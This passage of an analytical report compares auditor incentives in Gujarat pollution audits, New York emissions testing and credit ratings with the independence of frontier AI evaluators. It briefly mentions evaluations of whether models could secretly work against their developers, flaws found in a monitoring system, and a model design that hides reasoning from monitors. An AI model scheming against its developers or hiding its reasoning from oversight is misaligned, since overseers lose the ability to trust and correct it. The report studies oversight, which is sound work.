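Technical staff from engineering colleges did the back-checks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor, and their colleges could not audit these plants. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

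Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the ordinary plants without warning the auditors beforehand. For particulate matter, a mixture of fine particles and droplets in chimney gases, auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Auditors had put 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the back-checks found only 19%. They apparently preferred readings that would pass without looking suspiciously low. They also reported some very clean plants as only just compliant, presumably because inventing a passing number was cheaper than taking a real measurement.

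Across all pollutants, 56% of back-check readings at ordinary plants met the standard, and the auditors' readings were 29 percentage points more likely to do so. The new rules reduced that gap by 23 points, or about 80%, and cut the average understatement of pollution levels by nearly 70%. Under the new rules, 39% of auditors' particulate readings still fell in the band just below the limit, compared with only 14% of back-check readings. The 2012 draft therefore overstated the improvement when it called the bias essentially eliminated.

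### The same auditors under both sets of rules

The researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random, but auditors volunteered for the scheme. If honest auditors were more likely to join, their reports would have been more accurate even if the rules hadn't changed anyone's behaviour.

Some audit firms (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second) worked under both sets of rules at once, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at ordinary ones. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the result isn't explained by which firms volunteered to work under the new rules. The higher fee alone doesn't explain it either, because a firm that spent the extra money on better staff or equipment should have become more accurate at its ordinary plants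 too.

A stricter version of this test compares each audit reading with its back-check, which accounts for any real difference in pollution between plants. Within the same firms, the understatement shrank by 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), compared with 0.21 across all auditors. The 0.15 estimate uses less data, and an effect at least that large would appear roughly one time in eight even if the rules made no difference. The evidence on reported compliance is much stronger.

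These auditors knew how to measure pollution and did it properly when the rules rewarded them for it. The regulator had already certified all of them, so a tougher entry exam would probably not have helped much. Tougher entry requirements may not help much in AI either, where several proposals would license competent auditors and then let developers choose among them.

### What made the auditors honest?

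Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much false reporting would have fallen if the only change had been to pay auditors from a central pool.

The parts of the package probably depended on each other. Random assignment and central payment reduce *B*, since a plant can't reward leniency with more work. Back-checks raise *q*. A decent fee raises *L*, because an auditor has more to lose if the regulator bars it. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or share it with the plant. Back-checks would also be less effective if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. A randomly assigned auditor would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them.

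There is some evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and back-checks. The pollution levels that auditors reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when accuracy pay began. This is a large change, since a rise half that size in one standard measure of organic water pollution would nearly equal the legal limit. Accuracy pay started for everyone at once, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump, but there is no obvious alternative. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks worked independently of pay. Auditors who had recently had a back-check at an ordinary plant became more accurate at ordinary plants, where accuracy earned them nothing.

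The higher fee probably did little by itself. Duflo and colleagues estimate that travel, sampling and laboratory work added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. The new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, so auditors who did the work properly were no better off on average.

The 2012 draft also reports that auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty. One would expect this if *B* matters, because a client values leniency most where a penalty is most likely. Credit ratings show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

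Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. J-PAL, a research centre whose affiliates ran the experiment, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now picks the auditor and that neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice. Plants still pay a fixed fee for the audit but no longer choose the auditor, the combination that looked harmless in the laboratory.

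India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that also require random assignment of auditors and bar them from checking their own consulting work. The rules leave the audit fee to later guidelines. Some passages refer to audits that a project's company assigns to an auditor, so it is unclear whether companies can still choose their auditor in some cases.

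### Did honest audits reduce pollution?

About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured emissions at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Most of this came from water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants probably cut their pollution because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator's records show that it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found a reading less than 1.5 times the limit, but in over 70% of cases where the reading was more than ten times the limit. In terms of the deterrence condition *pS*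 > *G*, honest audits raised the detection rate *p* for every plant, but the consequence *S* was large only for the worst polluters.

A few ordinary plants with extremely high readings account for part of the estimated fall in pollution. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations and makes it only borderline significant. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were real, since the same plants had a record of violations and also scored badly on other pollutants. That seems reasonable, but the evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence that auditors became more honest.

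The researchers also tested extra government inspections, which they describe in a separate report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). They report that raising inspections from about two a year to four produced more citations but no significant fall in pollution, and suggest this was because penalties were still several steps away from an inspection. These results were preliminary, and the estimated fall of about 0.1 standard deviations is too close to the effect of the audit reform to show that honest audits work better than more inspections.

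Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including the cost to plants of cleaning up, and brought benefits of $7,300, though they warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment lasted only two years, and they note that the back-checkers might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### Could the same reforms work for AI audits?

Pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. Two competent people who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so if one reports half as much as the other, the gap should be investigated. But competent evaluators can honestly disagree about whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because they draw out its abilities in different ways. If auditors' pay depended on agreement with a second evaluator, careful auditors would sometimes lose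 money for being right. They might also stick to standard tests, which would make audits worse at finding new dangers.

Some parts of an AI audit are easier to verify, like a chimney reading. A back-checker can establish whether the auditor ran the tests it described, whether the recorded outputs match the report, and whether a filter was switched on. Many auditors in Gujarat apparently failed at this basic level, so such checks could still catch a lot. They would be less useful against an auditor that ran every test but chose easy ones or interpreted the results generously. For such judgments *q* may stay low, which makes it more important to remove the developer's influence over *B*. Whether pooled funding could do that for AI depends on who would run the pool as well as who would pay into it.

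The regulator that received the Gujarat audits also had the power to punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits, and cited about a quarter of them for violations. Plants therefore already had reason to fear an honest report, and the reform made it more likely that the regulator would receive one. Even with closure as the official penalty, roughly three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year. AI developers, by contrast, can still decline most audits, and an unfavourable report rarely obliges anybody to act.

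## Do more competing auditors produce stricter or more lenient audits?

A developer that can choose its auditor can also hire several and publish only the best result. This makes an unsafe system more likely to get a passing audit, even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of passing an unsafe system. If the developer hires three, the chance that all three fail it is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the chance of at least one pass is about 49%. With five auditors, it is 67%.

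If the developer must publish every result and one failure counts as a failure overall, the system passes only when all three auditors miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. The table also gives the consequence *S* needed to deter a careless release worth $50 million.

| Auditors hired | Best result only: chance of a pass | *S* needed | All results, one failure counts: chance of a pass | *S* needed |
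|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $63 million | 20% | $63 million |
| 2 | 36% | $78 million | 4% | $52 million |
| 3 | 49% | $98 million | 0.8% | $50 million |
| 5 | 67% | $153 million | 0.03% | $50 million |

Audit shopping would cost a frontier developer very little. Brundage and colleagues estimate that five limited audits would cost at most $3 million. A developer in a hurry can run them at the same time.

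The table doesn't account for false alarms. If each auditor fails a safe system 10% of the time, three auditors will produce at least one failure for 27% of safe systems, and five will do so for 41%. With five auditors, the *S* needed then rises to about $85 million, more than the $71 million needed with one. If the majority of three auditors decides instead, it falls to about $58 million. So readers need to see all the results, but they shouldn't always treat a single failure as decisive.

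The table's figures also hold only if auditors don't share blind spots. Suppose instead that 10% of unsafe systems have a flaw that every auditor misses, and that each auditor independently misses one in nine of the rest, so each still passes 20% of unsafe systems. A developer that shops among three auditors then has a 37% chance of getting an unsafe system passed, instead of 49%. If the developer has to publish every result, the chance is about 10% instead of 0.8%, and adding auditors can't reduce it below 10%. If the auditors' blind spots are identical, the chance stays at 20% under either rule.

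### Vehicle inspections in New York

An auditor that keeps losing clients to more lenient rivals may lower its own standards. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues looked for this effect in 28 million vehicle emissions tests done at more than 11,000 licensed private facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010 (*Customer-Driven Misconduct*, 2013).

Most of these facilities were garages, petrol stations or car dealers that also did repairs. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete on price. A car owner may spend thousands of dollars a year on servicing and repairs, and owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year. Owners could also take a failed car to another garage for a retest.

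Bennett and colleagues measured competition by counting the other facilities within 0.2 miles of each facility, which had 1.6 such rivals on average. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, about one in 100 cars that should have failed passed because of one more rival. The first rival had about three times that effect, and pass rates kept rising up to about the sixth.

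Busy areas might simply have cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues therefore compared cars of the same make, model and age, with similar mileage, in the same part of the state, and the effect grew slightly, to 0.09 points. Three further comparisons make an innocent explanation unlikely:

- Some facilities tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of neighbours.
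- Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch garages, and competition had no clear effect on their results.
- Competition raised pass rates for cars built before 2001, by about 0.25 points per rival, but had almost no effect on newer ones.

The difference between older and newer cars arose because one way of cheating worked more often on older cars. A mechanic can erase the fault codes in a car's computer just before the test, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which take many miles of driving to complete. The state allowed two incomplete self-checks on older cars but only one on newer ones. The tighter limit apparently removed most of the effect of competition, which is encouraging for the parts of an AI audit that can follow a fixed procedure.

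Nearby rivals raised pass rates at least three times as much at new facilities as at established ones. New facilities had few customers, and 40% closed within a year. With no rivals nearby, they passed almost one percentage point fewer cars than established facilities. By the study's figures, they became more lenient than established ones only where they had about five or more rivals within two blocks, and few facilities had that many. Bennett and colleagues' conclusion that entrants lead a race to the bottom therefore seems too strong.

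Competition seems to have reduced the share of strict garages more than it increased the share of very lenient ones. Of the garages with no rival nearby, 10.9% were in the strictest tenth of the state, compared with 9.1% of those with at least one. The difference in the share of very lenient garages was small enough to be due to chance.

An effect of one car in 100 is small compared with the fraud that already existed. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier estimates, from California, Mexico and New York, that between 20% and 50% of cars that should fail get a fraudulent pass. However, a garage with no rival within two blocks still competes with garages a mile away, so the study doesn't show how strict a true monopolist would be. The state also policed the market. In 2010 it made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

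The fixed price probably increased leniency, because it left few other ways to attract customers. The Gujarat reform also fixed auditors' fees, but plants no longer chose their auditors. A law that fixed the price of AI audits and let developers choose their auditors freely would be closer to the New York arrangement.

### Shopping for credit ratings

Car owners usually want a pass and have little use for an accurate result, so a garage gains nothing from a reputation for strictness. Credit ratings are different because investors use them to decide what to buy. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay, with AAA as the top grade. Standard & Poor's (S&P), Moody's and Fitch dominate the market. The borrower, or issuer, usually pays the agency, but investors should eventually stop trusting an agency if bonds it rated AAA keep defaulting.

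In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2010), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro modelled whether this is enough to keep agencies honest. In their model, a bond is equally likely to be good or bad, and each agency gets an imperfect signal of which it is. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. Some investors understand these incentives, while others trust any published rating. If a bond defaults and investors discover that an agency inflated its rating, they ignore that agency from then on.

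An agency in this model inflates ratings when its fee is worth more than the reputation it expects to lose. An AI auditor faces the same trade-off between a client's future business and the risk of exposure. Agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when defaults are rare and more investors trust the ratings. AI auditors could face similar conditions while serious accidents remain rare.

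More surprisingly, Bolton and colleagues found that two honest agencies serve the market worse than one. If one agency rates a bond good and the other rates it bad, the ratings cancel out, and an investor who saw both would learn nothing. But the issuer publishes only the good one and sells the bond to trusting investors at a high price. With a single agency, the issuer has only one chance of a good rating.

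This result depends on having enough trusting investors, since sophisticated ones notice when a rating is missing. The AI equivalent of a trusting investor is a customer who sees a favourable audit and doesn't ask how many other auditors the developer tried. A regulation that requires "an audit" without making the developer disclose the other auditors it tried would have much the same effect.

Competition has one advantage in the model. A second good rating is worth less to the issuer than the first, so competing agencies charge lower fees and have less to gain from inflating ratings. Two honest agencies are better than one that inflates. But this advantage disappeared when Bolton and colleagues extended the model so that an agency's reputation depended on its future profits. A single agency and a pair then became honest under the same conditions, and the single agency was always better.

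In the model, if issuers must buy and publish ratings from both agencies, the agencies have no reason to inflate them and investors get all the available information. Another remedy is to require issuers to pay before they see a rating and to publish every rating they pay for. In 2008 New York's attorney general and the three big agencies agreed on upfront payment. This stops agencies from inflating ratings to earn a fee, but the issuer can still hide a bad rating unless publication is compulsory.

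An issuer can still get around compulsory publication by sounding out agencies informally before hiring any of them. Agencies that are paid regardless of their findings may also put less effort into their analysis, so Bolton and colleagues recommend some oversight of their methods.

### Did Fitch make its rivals more lenient?

In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 but about a third by 2007. It grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, could test the effect of competition by comparing how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed as Fitch's share changed.

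They found that where Fitch gained market share, ratings rose and became less closely related to bond prices. S&P's ratings, the only ones they used for this test, also became worse at predicting default. Companies with a speculative grade (below BBB) were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a higher grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

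Ratings shopping can't easily explain this. S&P and Moody's rate nearly all publicly issued US corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so a company can't suppress a bad rating from either agency. Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave the agencies less reason to protect theirs. If that is right, compulsory publication alone won't keep competing auditors strict.

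Fitch may instead have grown fastest in industries where ratings would have risen anyway. But Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profitability or its demand for debt. Company accounts predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so those industries weren't harder to assess. The results also held when they replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based on its share in 1995.

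Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, used the same measure of competition but corrected for industry characteristics that researchers can't observe directly. They found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn's result on how competition affects corporate bond ratings therefore remains disputed.

The evidence of leniency is stronger for structured products, which are securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* studied new rating agencies that entered this market when the established ones had a very poor reputation. The newcomers gave higher ratings than the established agencies, which seem to have become more generous as the newcomers gained market share. The established agencies also gave higher ratings where issuers shopped around more.

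S&P's experience in commercial mortgage securities illustrates the temptation to lower standards to win business. According to Baghai and Becker, in *Reputations and Credit Ratings*, S&P lost its place in a large part of that market because of a procedural mistake. It then eased its standards relative to other agencies and won back some of the business, even though an agency that has lost its reputation might be expected to become stricter to restore it.

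Structured products are probably the better comparison for frontier AI. Becker and Milbourn point out that agencies can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts, but the issuer of a structured product can prevent a rating by withholding information. AI developers can similarly block an audit of their internal systems by refusing access.

More competition hasn't always lowered standards. Becker and Milbourn cite a study which found that insurance company ratings became more informative after a second agency entered the market. They also cite evidence that competition improved the work of stock analysts, who are paid indirectly by the investors who use their advice. Analysts make short-term forecasts, so their mistakes soon become obvious, whereas a bond may take 10 or 20 years to mature. AI evaluators might similarly build a reputation fairly quickly for predicting how often a model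 will make everyday errors, but not for judging the risk of a rare catastrophe.

### Rivals paid by investors

Egan-Jones, a small US rating agency, has traditionally charged investors instead of issuers. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to default risk, and investors learned more from changes in them. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation, since investors could now compare its ratings with Egan-Jones's.

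China has a similar agency, the China Bond Rating Company. *What role does the investor-paid rating agency play in China?* (Huang and Shen, 2019) reports that where this agency covered an issuer, the established agencies were more likely to downgrade that issuer and less likely to upgrade it, and the quality of their ratings improved. Neither study is an experiment. An investor-paid agency may begin covering a company just when investors start to worry about it, and that worry could by itself lead other agencies to examine the company more closely.

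The companies also seem to have changed their behaviour, which is closer to deterrence than a change in ratings is. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially when they had strong reasons to conceal it. Companies also reversed some of the accounting choices that had made their earnings look better. Coverage by S&P had no such effect.

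Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with each of the three big agencies, which issuers pay. They found that neither payment model consistently produced stricter or more accurate ratings. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often but also reversed them more often.

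These results are compatible with Xia's. A rival can make S&P more careful without being better than S&P, as long as it sometimes catches S&P's mistakes and doesn't depend on the same clients. S&P's high accuracy may be partly due to that pressure. A small independent AI evaluator could likewise make a larger auditor more careful by publishing results that might contradict the larger auditor's.

In *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies*, Bongaerts (2019) uses a theoretical model to explain why investor-paid agencies don't take over the market even when they are more accurate, because other investors can benefit from the information without paying for it. AI audits have the same problem, since once one customer has paid for a report, others can read it or copy that customer's decision.

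### When investors also want high ratings

Investors don't always want accurate ratings either. US insurers have to hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators measure that risk partly by ratings. An insurer therefore benefits from a bond with a high yield and an inflated rating, because it earns the extra return without holding the extra capital.

*Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Among bonds that both agencies rated, Egan-Jones gave the higher-yielding ones better ratings than Moody's did. This difference was larger when the better rating could reduce the capital an insurer had to hold, according to Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*.

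An investor-paid agency can also depend too heavily on one client. In June 2022 the US securities regulator, the SEC (2022), charged Egan-Jones with breaking conflict-of-interest rules. The SEC found that the company's founder had taken part in a rating while influenced by sales considerations. Egan-Jones had also continued to rate a company that supplied more than 10% of its revenue, according to Investment Executive's *SEC sanctions rating agency for conflicts*. Egan-Jones paid a $1.7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. Later that year, the SEC charged S&P, which is paid by issuers, because its sales staff had pressured analysts over the rating of a mortgage security, so neither payment model had kept sales and analysis apart.

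The conflict is sharper when the agency discloses a rating only to the investor who pays for it, as with the private ratings that US life insurers increasingly use. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) found that the insurers most affected by a proposed change in capital rules greatly increased their use of private ratings. Bonds with these ratings carried extra risk worth about three notches, or steps on the rating scale. A substantial part of that extra risk came from the bonds being harder to sell, so the three notches overstate how much default risk the ratings concealed.

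Another 2026 study, by Li, Oh and Ricciardi, followed 650 US life insurers. Insurers were about twice as likely to write down a privately rated bond within a year as a publicly rated one with the same grade, according to Swedroe's *Private Ratings, Hidden Risks*. The loss rates were still below 1%, though The Royal Gazette notes that these were fairly good years for borrowers. KBRA, an agency that sells private ratings, objects that the study's main conclusions rest on assumptions that go beyond the data, according to Private Equity Wire.

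Egan-Jones is now a large supplier of these ratings. Realtid's *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen*, a Swedish report from November 2026, says the firm issued more than 3,200 of them in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly one rating per analyst every two working days. Its founder credits this output to investment in technology, including AI. Some large investment firms, including Apollo and Carlyle, have said in fund documents that they don't accept Egan-Jones's ratings.

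### What decides the direction?

Auditors adapt to the customers who can take their business elsewhere, so the effect of competition depends on what those customers want as well as on who pays. Egan-Jones seems to have made S&P more careful when Egan-Jones's customers wanted early warning of defaults, but its own ratings seem to have been generous when they wanted relief from capital rules. AI customers could differ in the same way. Some could be insurers that pay for accidents, and others could be companies that only need a certificate to show their own regulator.

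It also matters whether a developer can hide an unfavourable result. A disclosure rule would have to cover audits that the developer abandons and keep a failure on the record when the developer changes auditors. Otherwise a developer that failed could try another auditor, as New York's drivers tried another garage. Disclosure stops a developer from picking the best of several results, but it doesn't stop auditors from becoming more lenient in the hope of being hired again, which is why the dispute over Fitch matters for AI.

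If developers choose the auditors and can hide the results, more competition will probably make audits more lenient. If they choose the auditors but have to publish every result, competition could make audits either stricter or more lenient. Competition is most likely to make audits stricter when auditors work for people who would bear the cost of a missed failure, and when others can see the results. Egan-Jones could challenge S&P's ratings because listed companies have to publish their accounts, but an AI auditor working for customers or insurers would need permission from the developer, or a law, to see a developer's internal models.

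## How independent are the evaluators of frontier AI today?

Developers let some outsiders see their internal models, but mostly on terms the developers set. An evaluator may depend on a developer for fees, free use of its models, permission to publish, enough time for testing, or other business. The evaluator's staff may also have friends at the company or own shares in it. Fees get the most public attention, but evaluators' disclosures suggest that access matters more.

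### Fees

OpenAI offers to pay every outside organisation that assesses its models, in money or in free use of its API, though some decline payment. OpenAI promised in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that payment never depends on the results. This rules out the worst kind of fee, but OpenAI still decides whom to hire to assess its next model.

Some evaluators want to charge for their work. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research asks for a fair market price because it wants evaluation to become a normal, well-established industry. It refuses work whose pay depends on the outcome and takes no separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates.

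METR is stricter about funding, accepting no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. According to CNBC, it also took no payment from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Its money comes from foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK's AISI, plus a small contract with the European AI Office. Many of these donors presumably worry about AI, so alarming findings could help METR raise money, which would bias it in the opposite direction from a developer's fee.

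### Free computing power and model access

NPR reported that METR gets subsidised use of companies' models and access to unreleased ones, and that METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to keep a "cordial relationship with AI companies".

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually open about the effects of its agreements with AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and unpublished information about how they monitor them. None of the four could veto the report. But METR let any company leave silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew, just as investors can't tell whether an issuer has hidden a bad credit rating.

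The companies could also redact their own unpublished information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations influenced these choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Leaving out weak claims is reasonable, but avoiding comparisons weakens deterrence more, because customers can't move to a safer developer if they don't know which one is safer.

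METR could lose access to a company's next model if it reports a failure. A lenient report is unlikely to be exposed, because hardly anyone else outside the company sees the same evidence.

METR nevertheless criticises developers. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI automating research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access. An evaluator can evidently criticise a developer and keep its role, at least when the developer wants to show that it accepts scrutiny.

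### Control over publication

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required evaluators to get its written approval before publishing anything. They also made whatever an evaluator learned from an unreleased model OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator that found a serious danger before release therefore could not warn the public without OpenAI's consent. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

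When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it said it did not change its conclusions or tone because of their review (METR, 2026). But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on unpublished information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

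The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in that summer was more contentious. METR and Redwood Research had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. According to Reuters, the two groups edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings, but said they had also considered the risk that the report would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Even an evaluator that is willing to lose its own access may soften a report to protect access for other evaluators.

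METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring system between July 21 and August 11. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell how much is missing.

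### Time, and the AEF-1 standard

A short deadline also lowers the detection rate, even if no one censors the report. SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, compared with the 20 that AEF-1 describes as often necessary, and it reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

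Readers know about the four days because SecureBio disclosed them under AEF-1. The standard sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and includes questions about the evaluator's working conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio's answers let readers compare the time it agreed to, the time it got and the time the standard recommends.

This is useful because the "system cards" that developers publish with new models often mention an outside evaluation without explaining how the evaluator reached its results. But AEF-1 can't make a developer give evaluators more time. It helps deter harm mainly if customers or officials give less weight to a four-day test.

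### Other business with the developer

Accenture has two commercial reasons to be lenient with Anthropic. Anthropic pays a fee to Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and another part of Accenture promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the potential conflict.

Arthur Andersen risked losing its consulting fees if it upset Enron. Accenture could lose business even if Anthropic took criticism well, because a harsh report on Anthropic's models could also put off the companies to which Accenture promotes them. There is no public evidence that this has influenced Faculty's work, which began only in the autumn of 2026. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports.

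Anthropic said it was paying directly because the work was important and urgent, and that it would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

### Shares and personal ties

Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, is one of OpenAI's outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that, according to The Information, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz leaves readers to judge Goodfire's motives, but thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. If a developer might buy an evaluator, the evaluator's owners have a financial reason to stay on good terms with the developer, and a fee policy doesn't remove that reason.

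Personal ties are common too. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some staff of AI companies. It disclosed that some people directly involved in one evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, which NPR describes as balancing "required skills and potential bias". Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it.

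### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." Embedded evaluators could see much more than a tester with only API access, so they should be able to find failures that a developer could otherwise hide.

In October, Anthropic published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, and OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares embedded work at both companies with SecureBio's more limited role at Anthropic.

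| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | Company computers, office space and internal tools, but no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto; it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Enough for a narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
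| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Versions of the model from that run, and its training and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
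| Transluce at OpenAI | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Selected models, tests and results | Cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Helps monitor and debug training runs | The internal activity of models | Mainly informs OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of these. Outside the excluded categories, Anthropic's staff can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on similar risks. If METR thinks a redaction was unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the content, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Apollo has a weaker version of this right, which lets it explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. OpenAI may not remove evidence simply because a finding is unfavourable,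 but if it removes the evidence behind a conclusion for another reason, readers would have to take that conclusion on trust.

OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. The assessors have narrow tasks and can't read Slack, where employees message each other. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four really seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

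Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. They mostly evaluate models and safeguards, so they can't do much to deter a developer from breaking its own rules. METR's work at Anthropic covers company practices, so it comes closer to an audit.

Evaluators' funding varies at both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR accepts no fees from developers, and CNBC reported that several nonprofits planned to use their own money to try out parts of embedded evaluation at Anthropic. Apollo's policy is to ask for a market-rate fee, and OpenAI's is to offer one.

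Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't dismiss its examiners over a report it dislikes, whereas METR is at Anthropic under an agreement that no law currently obliges Anthropic to renew.

Withholding model architecture from evaluators could also matter, because architecture can affect how well anyone can monitor a model. Articles about OpenAI's Astra in September 2026 described a design that improves performance while making the model's reasoning less visible to people. An evaluator who doesn't know about such a feature may overestimate how much a monitor can catch. Anthropic fears leaks because its evaluators may also work for other developers, but Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company tries to share architectural details,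 after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

### Will employees talk to evaluators?

Those articles prompted an investigation at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. On October 1, 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

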